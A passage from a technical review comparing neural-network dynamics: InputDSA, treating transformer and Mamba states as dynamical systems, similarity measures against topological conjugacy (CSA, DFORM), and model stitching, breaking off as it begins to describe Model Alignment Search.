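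If a share q of the digits are ones, the fitted operator is 1 − 2q, which is 0.5 when a quarter of the digits are ones and −0.5 when three quarters are. Two recordings of the same network, one with each input, would then be at a distance of 1 only because their inputs differed.

An obvious remedy is to add the digit to the fit:

sₜ = a·sₜ₋₁ + b·uₜ

For fair digits, the best b is the average of sₜuₜ, which equals the average of sₜ₋₁ and is zero in a long recording. Both coefficients are therefore zero, and the fit still explains nothing about P. The fit does identify the copying unit, for which b is 1, but it doesn't distinguish P from the coin-flipping unit. The digit multiplies the state, so neither predicts anything without the other. Using nonlinear functions of each separately would not help, because any function of a two-valued quantity is a constant plus a multiple of that quantity.

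Fitting a separate operator for each symbol solves the problem. P's operator is +1 for a zero and −1 for a one, whatever the mix of digits. To compare two networks, we look for a single C that aligns the operators for every symbol, much as conjugacy requires one translation h for all inputs. At any gain above zero, the best C for P and Q leaves a mismatch of √2 on each symbol, or 2 in total.

This calculation covers one idealised unit, and trained networks may be less extreme. The remedy also scales badly with vocabulary size. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need 50,000 operators, and most tokens occur too rarely to fit one.

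### InputDSA

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, take the cheaper route of adding the input as a linear term. The method has five steps:

1. Record the states and inputs of both systems.
2. Extend both with delays, or with other nonlinear functions.
3. For each system, estimate a state operator A and an input operator B together, so that the next state is approximately A times the current state plus B times the input.
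4. Form the matrix K = (B, AB, A²B, …), up to a chosen number of steps. The block AⁱB is the effect that an input still has on the state i steps after it first arrives.
5. Find the orthogonal matrix C that minimises ‖CK₁ − K₂‖². This is the joint distance.

The columns of K are states, so C multiplies K on one side only. This makes the last step an ordinary Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution and avoids DSA's slow search. With C fixed, the method also gives a state distance, ‖CA₁Cᵀ − A₂‖², and an input distance, ‖CB₁ − B₂‖². Researchers can instead choose C to minimize either distance separately.

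The joint distance reflects only the dynamics that an input can trigger. If B is zero, K is zero regardless of A. B is zero for P on random digits, so the distance would treat P as matching every other system whose input has no linear effect. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes additive inputs and may fail when inputs are multiplicative.

When only some of the units are recorded, an input may first reach unrecorded units and affect the recorded ones several steps later. The input operator estimated by ordinary regression then includes some of the network's own dynamics. InputDSA therefore uses subspace identification, a technique from control engineering that infers the hidden part of the state from past inputs and recordings before estimating A and B.

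The main test used simulated networks of 20 units, of which the researchers recorded only two. They combined two state matrices with two input matrices to make four systems, and ran each four times with different inputs and starting states. The silhouette score measures how well the distances group the runs that share a matrix, and 1 is the best value. In one example set, the scores were these:

| Fit | Runs grouped by state matrix | Runs grouped by input matrix |
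|---|---|---|
| DSA, without inputs | 0.60 | not available |
| Regression with inputs | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Subspace identification with inputs | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Subspace identification also gave the best separation across 100 random repetitions. DSA recovered much of the grouping without using the inputs, so ignoring them does not always ruin a comparison. But the simulated input was added to the state, as the method assumes, so the test provides little evidence about networks like P.

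In brain recordings, the true input is often unknown, so researchers must use a proxy such as the animal's movement. Huang and colleagues distorted the inputs in ten ways, including adding noise, smoothing and removing some channels. The resulting distances generally correlated above 0.75 with the originals until the distortion was about as large as the signal. They then compared recurrent networks at 20 stages of training on a reaching task. State distances stayed close to the originals even when the proxy was random noise, but input distances did so only when the proxy correlated with the true input. The random-noise result suggests that the state comparison depended little on input information in that task, so the result is weak evidence that proxies work where inputs matter more.

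In another experiment, 15 simulated flies, each controlled by a recurrent network, learned to find the source of an odour in turbulent wind. The five best succeeded in 20% to 65% of trials and the five worst never did. The best networks responded to input similarly to one another and differently from the worst, but the two groups' state operators did not differ significantly, so comparing state operators alone would not have distinguished the groups. In recordings from rats that were deciding which side had played more clicks, the estimated influence of input fell by a median of 48% after the rats committed to a choice.

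In *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA*, Mai and Clarke (2026) applied the method to 100 echo state networks, in which the recurrent connections are fixed and only the readout is trained. The networks controlled simulated bodies that swam, hopped or walked. On the swimming task, the ten best networks had similar dynamics despite widely different wiring, while the dynamics of the ten worst varied more. Subspace identification became numerically unstable and gave distances above a million, so Mai and Clarke used ordinary regression instead. The networks' inputs included the body's own movements. Networks that swim well probably receive similar inputs, which alone could make their fitted operators more alike.

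### What counts as state and time

A recurrent network passes its state from one position in the sequence to the next, but for a transformer, state and time can each be defined in at least two ways. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) distinguishes the passage of a text through the layers from the generation of successive tokens.

If layer depth is treated as time, the state has a fixed size for a given text, but each layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step. A single operator fitted across all layers would therefore average many different rules. Farid counts only 6 to about 100 steps, too few for fixed points and long-run behaviour to have their usual meaning. DSA is also sensitive to speed, which matters when models differ in depth. If one model does in 24 layers what another does in 12, a direction that shrinks to 0.81 of its size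 per layer in the shallower model should shrink to 0.9 per layer in the deeper one.

If token position is time, the rule stays the same but the state grows. To process a new token, a transformer reads from a cache that holds two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token at every layer. In the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, each token adds 18,432 numbers to the cache. The complete states after 100 and 101 tokens therefore have different sizes. No square matrix can map one to the other, so the rule has no eigenvalues in the usual sense. The system also cannot return to an earlier state, so when generated text "loops", only the recent tokens repeat, as Farid points out.

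Researchers can avoid this by recording only the newest token's hidden state at one layer, which has a fixed size. But that vector is not a complete state, because the next vector may depend on something in the cache from a thousand tokens earlier, which 20 delays would not capture.

The recorded vectors can also follow a rule that the transformer does not use. Suppose a transformer recounts all the ones at every token, and at some layer its hidden state always equals P's. Every measure would then give a perfect score, even one with a separate operator for each symbol. But attention reads from the layer below, so one token's hidden state never feeds into the next token's hidden state at the same layer. Only an intervention would reveal this difference from P, such as flipping the parity in one token's hidden state at that layer. The next token's parity there would still be correct in the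 transformer, while in P the error would persist.

State space models have a true recurrent state of fixed size. In Mamba, a widely used state space model for language, each layer's state follows

hₜ = Fₐ(cₜ) ∘ hₜ₋₁ + F_b(cₜ)

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry and cₜ is a mixture of the latest few inputs. A short convolution produces this mixture, normally from the last four tokens, so the complete state also includes the previous three inputs to each layer. The factor Fₐ(cₜ) depends on the input and multiplies the state, as the digit does in P. InputDSA's additive form therefore suits older state space models with constant A and B, but not Mamba. Mamba also has a residual stream, the vector that each layer revises and passes up to the next. It is easier to compare with a transformer's hidden states, but it is not what the model carries forward in time.

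### Sequence layers as delay embeddings

We can also compare architectures by how well each one reconstructs a known system. In *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models*, Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024) trained one-layer transformers and one-layer linear state space models to predict one noisy variable of the Lorenz system. A good prediction requires information about the other two variables, which are not in the input. By Takens's theorem, enough past values of the observed variable contain this information. Both kinds of layer combine past values, so the researchers treated the layer's output as a delay embedding and measured its quality.

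They measured how well a decoder could recover the two hidden variables, how many of each state's 20 nearest neighbours were also neighbours in the true system, and how uncertain the future remained once the layer's output was known. Before training, the state space models scored better on all three measures. The transformers started much worse but gradually approached the same quality. Models with better embeddings also tended to predict better, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.76 for decoding and neighbour overlap. The state space models predicted slightly better overall but were more sensitive to noise.

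For the linear case, *Linear Recurrent Neural Networks as Time-Delay Embeddings* (Ng and Kutz, 2026) gives the condition that the matrix mapping delayed inputs to delayed network states must have full row rank.

These results concern the information in a layer's output. Two layers that both embed the Lorenz system contain equivalent information about it, but one may accumulate that information over time while the other gathers it again from past inputs at each step. The results compare each network's output with an outside system, so they do not show that the two networks share an algorithm.

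### Direct comparisons between architectures

Few studies directly compare a transformer with a recurrent or state space model, and most of those compare features or geometry in the residual stream. Even recent studies of several architectures may not compare their dynamics. In *Pixels over Symbols*, Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained five architectures, including recurrent networks and transformers, on visual memory tasks, but their main DSA analysis compares versions of one architecture, the LSTM.

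In one experiment, recurrent weights trained on symbolic descriptions of objects were frozen, and only the connections into and out of them were retrained on features extracted from photographs. With five or more principal components, the resulting dynamics were no further from those of networks trained entirely on photographs than two such networks were from each other. When the frozen recurrent weights were untrained, the dynamics remained far from those of the photograph-trained networks, so the shared photographs alone did not produce the match. However, each trial had only six time steps, and the fit ignored the inputs.

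Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, compare recurrent networks and state space models trained on a working memory task. Their metric similarity analysis measures how each network stretches small changes in its input. It compares the two networks' matrices JᵀJ, where J is the matrix of a network's responses to small changes at one input. The distance at that input is 1 − √(smallest ratio / largest ratio), where each ratio compares the squared lengths to which the two networks stretch a direction. If one network stretches one direction to twice the length that the other does and they agree on the rest, the distance is 0.5. The method found differences between the two architectures' dynamics, but Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino note that conjugate systems can also differ in this way.

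In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed comparison for language models, between Mamba and Pythia, a transformer of similar size that uses the same tokens and training text. Individual neurons showed almost no match. They then trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly. These correlations averaged 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models with different random seeds and 0.81 between two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model.

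By this measure, models with different architectures differ only slightly more than models that share an architecture but start from different random seeds. This conclusion is weakened by Mamba having twice as many layers as Pythia, which gave each Pythia feature twice as many candidates to match. It is also weakened because the pairs with correlations near 1 mostly responded to single tokens, such as a particular word ending or punctuation mark. Any two models that read the same text are likely to represent such tokens, whatever they compute next. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

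The architectures look less alike in the geometry of whole populations. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, found that one direction dominates the variance in transformers' residual streams, while the variance in Mamba models is spread more evenly. In a hybrid model, the dominance rose after each attention layer and fell over the following Mamba layers. Because high-variance directions dominate CKA, they whitened the activity before comparing it. CKA was then low over general text but much higher among sentences about a single relation, such as countries and their capitals. Part of this rise may come from the inputs, because Ben-Artzy and Schwartz recorded each state at the last token of the answer, which is identical in sentences with the same answer. The nearest neighbours of individual tokens also overlapped strongly between the architectures. The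 study leaves out Mamba's recurrent state, so it does not compare what the models carry from one token to the next.

Other recent work treats such scores with caution. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) argues that CKA is too coarse to identify which concepts produce a match, and *NinaXander* (2026), which joins frozen models from different families, uses CKA only as an auxiliary indicator. *Infrared Universality of Collective Dynamics across Transformer and State-Space Architectures* (2026) examines dynamics and reports that transformer and Mamba blocks both develop a broad range of slowly changing modes. This does not show that their spectra are identical, and different algorithms could produce identical spectra.

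### Recall tasks and interventions

Interventions have revealed differences that these scores were not designed to find. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models on associative recall, in which a model reads pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9", then sees the key "C" again and must answer "3". Each test sequence had 32 pairs.

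The researchers replaced the relevant key with a wrong one, which ruined the answer. They then restored the original activity at a single position between the first and second layers. If restoring it at the value ("3") rescues the answer, the first layer must have stored the key there for the second to find. This two-step method is called induction. If restoring it at the final query rescues the answer, the first layer has already retrieved what the model needs. For the widest models, the probability of the correct answer was:

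| Model | Original | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Based | 99% | 7% | 99% | 7% |
| Mamba | 90% | 5% | 5% | 90% |

Based combines short convolutions with a simplified form of attention. It uses induction, as the transformer does, although their components differ. Mamba performs nearly as well on the task but uses a different mechanism, computed entirely in a single layer.

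A closer look at that layer weakened the contrast. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some degree, the short convolution carried information about the key to the token after the value, and the recurrent state handled the retrieval. Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba performs a kind of induction. Wang and colleagues had found the same one-token shift in a Mamba language model and concluded that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm. The two studies largely agree about the mechanism, but whether Mamba and transformers run the same algorithm depends on whether the description of the algorithm includes where and in how many layers the model stores the key-value pair.

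Models with different architectures can also learn the same algorithm. On a harder recall task, in which a key and its value need not be adjacent, Mamba models without the short convolution learned the transformer's two-layer method. These models would make a good test for similarity measures, because interventions have already established which ones share a mechanism. None of the studies described here has applied DSA or InputDSA to such a set of models.

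## Dynamical similarity against conjugacy

Ostrow and colleagues present DSA as a measure of how far two systems are from being conjugate, meaning that a one-to-one relabelling of states makes them match exactly. Godara and colleagues argue that DSA does not measure this, even when the fitted matrices are perfect. Conjugate systems can be far apart under DSA, and systems that are not conjugate can have a distance of zero. This is because DSA aligns the two fitted rules with a matrix C that must be orthogonal. A relabelling of states also gives an aligning matrix, but that matrix need not be orthogonal, and most orthogonal matrices do not come from any relabelling.

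### What a relabelling does to measurements

Suppose h translates states of one system into states of another. Any measurement v of the second system then becomes a measurement of the first, because we can translate the state and then apply v. The operator that makes this conversion is the composition operator of h:

(Tₕv)(x) = v(h(x))

Let F and G be the two systems' rules. If h is a conjugacy, h(F(x)) = G(h(x)), so every measurement v gives the same value on both sides. In terms of the Koopman operators K_F and K_G, this means

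TₕK_G = K_F Tₕ

So Tₕ aligns the two Koopman operators, which is what DSA uses C to do. But Tₕ also preserves products, meaning that multiplying two measurements and then converting the result is the same as converting each one and then multiplying.

Most orthogonal matrices lack this property. A measurement of Q's four counts is a list of four numbers, and a relabelling only reorders the list. The list (1, 0, 0, 0) stays the same when each entry is squared, and so does any reordering of it. A 45-degree rotation of the first two entries gives (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), which squares to (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), so no relabelling can produce that rotation. Godara and colleagues give an example with a continuous state x, in which an orthogonal operator swaps a constant measurement with one proportional to x. No relabelling can do that either, because relabelling the states leaves a constant measurement constant.

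Koopman operators also preserve products, so if two eigenfunctions have eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, their product is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.45. Ordinary regression does not guarantee this pattern. *Multiplicative Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2024) therefore builds the product rule into the fitted matrix, and *Deep Embedded Multiplicative DMD for Algebra-Preserving Koopman Learning* (2026) uses the same property. The objection to DSA would remain even with better fits, because an orthogonal C that aligns the two matrices could still fail to preserve products.

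A relabelling can also induce an operator that is not orthogonal. An orthogonal operator preserves the average squared value of every measurement. If we weight all states in an interval equally, a relabelling does this only when it does not stretch or compress any part of the interval. The mirror image x → −x qualifies, but doubling x does not. Godara and colleagues use the relabelling

h_θ(x) = x + θ sin(πx)

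on the interval from 0 to 1. At θ = 0.1 it stretches the states near 0 by 31% and compresses those near 1 by 31%, so its operator is not orthogonal.

Glaz (2024) notes that earlier work on distances between linear systems used the restriction to orthogonal matrices to reduce computation, without considering topological conjugacy. The restriction is also useful because it makes DSA a proper distance. Behrad and colleagues kept it in fastDSA, so the same objections apply there.

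### A false alarm

Three linear rules in the plane are enough to show how DSA can rank pairs wrongly:

A = [[0.9, 0], [0, 0.5]]

A′ = [[0.9, −2], [0, 0.5]]

A″ = [[0.9, 0], [0, −0.5]]

A and A′ are conjugate. The relabelling h(x, y) = (x + 5y, y) is a shear, which slides each state sideways in proportion to its height, and it turns A exactly into A′. Both rules have eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5. But the eigenvectors of A are at right angles, while those of A′ are only about 11 degrees apart. An orthogonal C preserves angles, so it cannot match them. Since A is symmetric, the smallest squared distance depends on the eigenvalues of the symmetric part of A′, which are 1.72 and −0.32:

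1.06 + 5.06 − 2(0.9 × 1.72 − 0.5 × 0.32) = 3.34

The first two numbers are the squared norms of A and A′. The DSA distance is the square root of the result, about 1.83.

A and A″ are not topologically conjugate, because A″ turns the plane over at every step, as a mirror does, while A does not, and no continuous relabelling can remove that difference. A discontinuous relabelling could match them, since under both rules one state stays at rest and every other state follows a path that never repeats. The DSA distance between A and A″ is 1.0, so DSA places this non-conjugate pair closer together than the conjugate pair.

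The full DSA procedure is less vulnerable than these matrices suggest, because rescaling to equal variance removes the false alarm when one recording is an exactly sheared copy of the other. The false alarm remains when the two systems visit differently shaped clouds of states. For example, if separate noise of equal strength in all directions drives A and A′, their distance after rescaling is 0.28, well below the distance of 1.0 between A and A″.

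### A false match

The opposite error can occur even with the complete, infinite-dimensional Koopman operators. Godara and colleagues construct two systems that are not conjugate but whose operators match exactly under a unitary alignment (the complex-number version of an orthogonal one).

A state of the first system is a sequence of zeros and ones that is infinite in both directions, and each step shifts the sequence by one place. The second system does the same with the digits 0, 1 and 2. Each state also contains a bit that never changes. All digits are equally likely and independent.

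To see why the operators match, consider a measurement that depends on the digit in one position and averages zero. After one step it becomes the same measurement of the next position, then of the one after that. These measurements, together with those of earlier positions, form an endless chain, and the Koopman operator moves each measurement one place along it. Products of measurements at several positions form chains in the same way. Apart from a few measurements that never change, everything we can measure in either system is made up of such chains. Both systems have infinitely many chains, so we can pair those of one system with those of the other, and the two operators then act on the paired chains in exactly the same way.

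However, the two systems have different numbers of states that return to themselves after n steps. A sequence returns after n steps if it repeats every n digits, so its first n digits determine it. Including the extra bit, the first system has 2 × 2ⁿ such states and the second has 2 × 3ⁿ, which gives 4 and 6 for one step, and 16 and 54 for three. A conjugacy would have to match these states one to one, so the systems cannot be conjugate.

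The pairing of chains works because it does not have to preserve products of measurements. In the binary system, a measurement that is 1 for one digit and −1 for the other averages zero, and its square is constant. No measurement of a single digit in the other system has both properties, because three equally likely values of the same size cannot average zero. A relabelling would have to preserve both properties, but an orthogonal alignment does not have to.

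DSA would fail in the same way on ordinary recordings of these systems. Suppose we record the current digit of each system and add delays. The newest digit is unpredictable, and the older ones move back by one place. Once both recordings have equal variance, the two fitted matrices are identical and the distance is zero.

### Conjugacy-based similarity analysis

Godara and colleagues propose an alternative, conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), which searches over relabellings instead of orthogonal matrices. It has five steps:

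1. Choose a list of measurements for each system, Φ for the first and Ψ for the second. These might be sines and cosines of the state.
2. Fit a matrix A that moves Φ forward one step, and a matrix B that does the same for Ψ.
3. Choose a family of candidate relabellings h_θ, where θ stands for one or more adjustable numbers.
4. For each candidate, find the matrix M_θ that best converts the first system's measurements into the second's at matching states, so that Ψ(h_θ(x)) ≈ M_θΦ(x).
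5. Calculate ‖M_θA − BM_θ‖ / ‖M_θ‖ and take the smallest value over θ.

The last expression compares stepping and then converting with converting and then stepping. M_θ doesn't have to be square, so the two lists of measurements can have different lengths. Godara and colleagues prove that as the amount of data grows, M_θ approaches the best approximation to the composition operator that the chosen measurements allow.

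Their main test uses the logistic map, f(x) = kx(1 − x), at ten values of k from 2 to 4. As k increases over this range, the map's behaviour changes from settling at a fixed point to moving chaotically. They calculated the distances among the ten maps as a reference, then replaced one map in each comparison with a copy relabelled by h_θ and checked whether the table of distances kept its pattern. In a second test, they kept the same dynamics but described one map in each comparison with polynomials instead of sines and cosines.

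A third test used delays, as DSA normally does. It used two contractions, which move a number towards 0.5 by shrinking its distance from 0.5 at each step. One multiplies that distance by 0.5 and the other by 0.8. Each contraction had a twin, which was the same system with its coordinates relabelled in a wavy way. Because each twin is conjugate to its original, the DSA distance between them should be zero.

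| Test | Result reported | CSA | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic maps, relabelled states | correlation with reference distances, θ up to 0.30 | close to 1 throughout | falls below 0.5 |
| Logistic maps, different measurements | correlation with reference distances | 0.977 | 0.671 |
| Contractions, 100 delays | distance between conjugate twins | at most about 0.08 | rises to between 0.5 and 0.8 |

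CSA also recovered the value of θ for each relabelled copy in the first test. In the third test, the CSA distance stayed near 0.02 at ranks from 5 to 99, so an overly low rank does not explain the difference between the methods.

DSA fails on the contractions for a reason already seen with Q at gain 0, where the fitted matrix lacked the −1. Every delayed value of the original contraction is a linear function of the current one, so the delays contain only one decaying measurement. The twin's wavy coordinates mix many measurements that decay at different rates, so its fitted matrix describes more of them. Godara and colleagues also left out the rescaling to equal variance, so the original DSA code might give different numbers.

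These tests favour CSA, as Godara and colleagues acknowledge, because the family of candidates contained the true relabelling in every experiment, and the search only had to find one or two numbers. The version with delays also needs each system's actual rule, because it calculates delayed values at unrecorded states. For two trained networks, the experimenter would have to propose a family of relabellings in many dimensions without knowing whether it contained the right one. Godara and colleagues suggest invertible neural networks for this but do not test them.

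A very flexible family of relabellings creates the opposite problem. Suppose the second system has a resting state, and a relabelling squeezes nearly all the sampled states into a tiny region around it. The second system's measurements are then almost constant, stepping barely changes them, and the CSA score is close to zero whatever the first system does. The relabelling is still one-to-one, so the method does not exclude it. The narrow families in the published tests do not contain such a relabelling.

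CSA is also not a metric. Its value can depend on the order of the two systems, and it need not obey the triangle inequality, so it is less suitable than DSA for clustering large numbers of networks.

### Constructing the relabelling

We can also construct the relabelling directly from the Koopman eigenfunctions. *On Matching, and Even Rectifying, Dynamical Systems through Koopman Operator Eigenfunctions* (Bollt, Li and colleagues, 2017) shows how this works in one dimension. If each system has an invertible eigenfunction with the same eigenvalue, we can match the states where the two eigenfunctions are equal. For example, a positive quantity x that grows at the rate x² reaches infinity in finite time, while a quantity y that grows at the rate y grows exponentially. The relabelling y = exp(−1/x) turns the first system into the second for as long as x remains finite.

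In higher dimensions, a single eigenvalue can have infinitely many unrelated eigenfunctions. Equal eigenvalues are then not enough to establish conjugacy, because a single relabelling must match all the chosen eigenfunctions of one system to those of the other. Bollt and colleagues mostly assume that the right eigenfunctions have already been chosen, although they show that restricting the allowed functions can make the choice unique.

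Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*, train a neural network to find the relabelling. Their method, DFORM, works on systems in continuous time, in which a rule gives each state a velocity. The relabelling φ combines an invertible linear map with a smooth, reversible deformation. At each sampled state x, DFORM calculates

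cos ∠(J f(x), g(φ(x)))

Here f and g are the velocities in the two systems, and J describes how φ stretches and turns small steps near x. The cosine is 1 if the translated velocity points in the same direction as the second system's velocity. Training adjusts φ to raise the average cosine in both directions of translation. Chen and colleagues use the smaller average as the score and call it orbital similarity.

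By default, the score ignores speed. A perfect score means that φ maps the paths of one system onto the paths of the other, even if the systems move along them at different rates. Chen and colleagues provide a version that also compares speed.

In tests on linear systems with up to 128 dimensions, DFORM scored above 0.95 when an invertible linear map related the two systems. When the systems were equivalent only under a nonlinear relabelling, a version of DFORM restricted to linear maps mostly scored above 0.8. Pairs with different numbers of growing and shrinking directions scored lower, and scores fell gradually as the difference increased. On two Van der Pol oscillators, which circle along differently shaped loops, the linear version scored 0.904 and the nonlinear version 0.971.

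Chen and colleagues also compared 30 models of brain activity with a simple two-dimensional system that cycles around a circle. Each model had 100 units and was fitted to scans of one resting person. Most models with a stable cycle scored above about 0.8, and most of the others scored below that. But some models without a stable cycle also scored high, so a high score did not establish that a model had one.

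DFORM can find many equally good relabellings, because moving every state forward along its own path by the same amount of time leaves the dynamics unchanged. In the linear tests, the relabellings it found were usually very different from the ones used to create the pairs. This does no harm there, since any exact match is enough to show equivalence. But in nonlinear networks, the search sometimes aligned the velocities near the origin almost perfectly while putting the other resting states in the wrong places. Chen and colleagues repeated the training from five starting points and kept the best result.

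They prove that this second problem affects any method that aligns only linear approximations, including DSA. Many linear maps align two such approximations exactly, but most of them send a resting state of one nonlinear system to a state that moves in the other. Restricting the maps to orthogonal matrices leaves far fewer possible matches, which is an argument for DSA's restriction.

DFORM's results also depend on which states are sampled. When Chen and colleagues sampled more states near the origin, the brain models' cycles matched less well. If training measures the mismatch only at translated states, DFORM can reduce the measured mismatch by squeezing or spreading those states, even when the systems match poorly. A flexible family could make CSA's results misleading in a similar way. DFORM also requires the rule itself, not just a recording, and cannot yet handle inputs that change continuously.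 Its basic form compares only systems with equal numbers of dimensions, but an extension matches a large system to a smaller template, as in the brain models.

### Conjugacy as a target

Even a perfect test of conjugacy might not answer a researcher's question. A leaky memory that keeps 99% of its value at each step retains 37% after 100 steps, while one that keeps 50% at each step retains almost nothing. The two are still topologically conjugate, just as halving a number is conjugate to dividing it by three. The two contractions in the CSA tests are also conjugate, so an ideal test of topological conjugacy would give both pairs a distance of zero. DSA would separate the two memories by 0.49, which seems more useful if the researcher wants to know how long a network retains information.

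Conjugacy is much stricter about rotation. *Testing topological conjugacy of time series* (Dłotko, Lipiński and Signerska-Rynkowska, 2023) points out that two rotations of a circle are conjugate only if they turn by the same angle, in the same or opposite directions. A network that advances a phase by 90 degrees per step is therefore not conjugate to one that advances it by 91, although their phases differ by only ten degrees after ten steps.

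Requiring a smooth relabelling with a smooth inverse would preserve the decay rates at resting states and so separate the two memories. Including inputs would separate them too. If both memories add the same input u at every step, the relabelling must satisfy

h(0.99x + u) = 0.5h(x) + u

for all x and u. Setting both to zero gives h(0) = 0, and setting only x to zero then gives h(u) = u. The equation now says that 0.99x equals 0.5x, which is false unless x is zero. The published tests of CSA and DFORM do not make this comparison, because they treat each system on its own, without a varying input.

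The false alarm between A and A′ also seems less serious for some purposes. A′ moves the state (0, 1) to (−2, 0.5), roughly doubling its size before it eventually shrinks, while A shrinks every state immediately. A network with the rule A′ would therefore temporarily amplify some disturbances. Conjugacy ignores this difference, but a researcher studying robustness to noise would want a measure that detects it.

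In other respects conjugacy is too strict. P and Q are not conjugate, even though merging states of Q produces P. Dłotko and colleagues call the weaker relation that allows merging semiconjugacy. CSA could accommodate it with little change, because its formula never uses the inverse of h. If h sends each of Q's four counts to its parity, and the measurements mark which count or parity is present, the score on a run of ones is exactly zero, a perfect match. No translation from P's two states to Q's four works, so the comparison would correctly be one-way. But if merging is allowed and the second system has a resting state, sending every state to that one also gives a perfect score. Requiring matching states to give the same output would rule out such trivial matches.

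A failed search for a relabelling does not prove that two systems are not conjugate, because the right relabelling may lie outside the family searched. For example, four of the ten logistic maps in the CSA tests have k between 2 and 3, and all four are topologically conjugate to one another. Any conjugacy between two logistic maps must leave x = 0.5 in place, since both maps peak there. The test family moves that point to 0.5 + θ, so only θ = 0 qualifies, and that relabelling changes nothing. CSA can therefore report a nonzero distance for every pair among these four maps, even with unlimited data. Proving that two systems are not conjugate requires showing that they differ in a property every conjugacy preserves, such as the number of fixed points or of states that return after n steps.

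A successful search proves conjugacy only if the relabelling works for every state. That is easy to check for small automata, but not for a trained network with a continuous range of states. Dłotko and colleagues developed several tests for recorded data. One pairs the states of two recordings, takes the nearest neighbours of a state in the first, and measures how far from that state's partner one must look in the second to find all the neighbours' partners. A continuous relabelling should keep neighbours close together. Such a test can provide evidence against a proposed relabelling, but Dłotko and colleagues stress that it cannot prove conjugacy. An arbitrarily small change to a system can create or destroy a resting state and so break a conjugacy, while recordings from before and after the change remain almost identical.

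Chen and colleagues used DFORM to compare a line attractor with two altered versions of it. One small change to the attractor's connections leaves a single resting state, and another leaves two stable states with an unstable one between them. Neither altered system is conjugate to the original, but both behave much like it. DFORM rated both as quite similar to the original, which is sensible if the aim is to predict behaviour but wrong if the aim is to test for conjugacy.

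## Swapping activity between networks: stitching, causal alignment and interpretive equivalence

None of the measures so far tests whether a network uses the activity that makes it resemble another network. For example, at high gains Q's third unit is the main reason that Q resembles P, but Q's output doesn't depend on it. Recording Q on more strings would not reveal this, because the third unit agrees with the output on every string.

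Intervening on the networks reveals the difference. If we flip the sign of Q's third unit in the middle of a string, Q's outputs stay the same, but if we turn the circle by a quarter, every later output changes. Flipping P's state also changes every later output. P's outputs therefore depend on its copy of the parity, whereas Q carries a copy that doesn't affect its outputs.

### Model stitching

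Model stitching intervenes on two networks at once. The experimenter runs one network, the sender, up to some layer and passes its activity through a simple map, the stitch, into the later layers of another network, the receiver. Training adjusts only the stitch. If the combination performs about as well as the receiver alone, researchers consider the two networks compatible at that layer.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) distinguishes between training the stitch to match output labels and training it to match the receiver's own activity where the networks join. Matching the activity can be too strict, because it penalises differences that don't affect what the later layers compute. The stitch must be simple, or it could learn the task by itself. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from an untrained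 network to measure how much the stitch learns.

P stitches into Q perfectly, although P lacks the count modulo 4. If s is P's state, a linear stitch with an added constant can set Q's circle to

((1 + s)/2, (1 − s)/2)

This is Q's state for a count of 0 when s is 1, and its state for a count of 1 when s is −1. Q then gives the right output for any continuation of the string. The stitch never produces the states for counts 2 and 3, because one working state per output is enough.

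In the other direction, the stitch can divide the activity of Q's third unit by g, for any gain g above zero, and pass the result to P. This also works perfectly, but it relies on a unit that has no effect in Q. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) describes both weaknesses in general terms. A stitch can use activity that has no effect in the sending network, and it doesn't have to reproduce the variety of the receiving network's states.

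Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, found more drastic cases in image classifiers trained on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. One network learned to classify the images by digit when colour was uninformative, and another by colour when the digit was uninformative. They then trained and tested stitches on images in which each digit always had the same background colour. At every layer they tried, stitching the colour network into the digit network gave higher accuracy than the digit network achieved alone.

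The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues removed the shapes. They took a network trained on plain patches of colour and trained the stitch to assign each colour to a digit. A receiver trained only on grey digits then reached 100% accuracy on the patches, compared with 99% on its own digits. Replacing the sender with ten clusters of random numbers also worked. Such clusters again gave 100% accuracy when stitched into the later layers of a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Smith and colleagues also stitched an ImageNet network into the last layer of a birdsong classifier. The combined network sorted ten kinds of photograph with 88.4% accuracy, compared with the birdsong classifier's 78.0% on birdsong.

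Their explanation is that the sender's activity forms a well-separated cluster for each class, and the stitch can move each cluster where the receiver needs it. When they added noise that blurred the random clusters, accuracy fell. The experiments with patches, noise and birdsong are more permissive than ordinary stitching because the stitch learns a task that the receiver never had. This does not apply to the first experiment, where both networks could already classify the test images. A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because a suitable map may exist that training did not find. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes the false matches to standard stitching not accounting for what each network ignores, and proposes a version that does.

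### Model Alignment Search

Grant's own method, Model Alignment Search (MAS), is stricter than stitching. It can replace only part of the receiver's state, and the swap must work in both directions. For two networks, it has five steps:

1. Give each network a rotation, R₁ or R₂, which may also rescale its states.
2. Run the two networks on different inputs and rotate their states.
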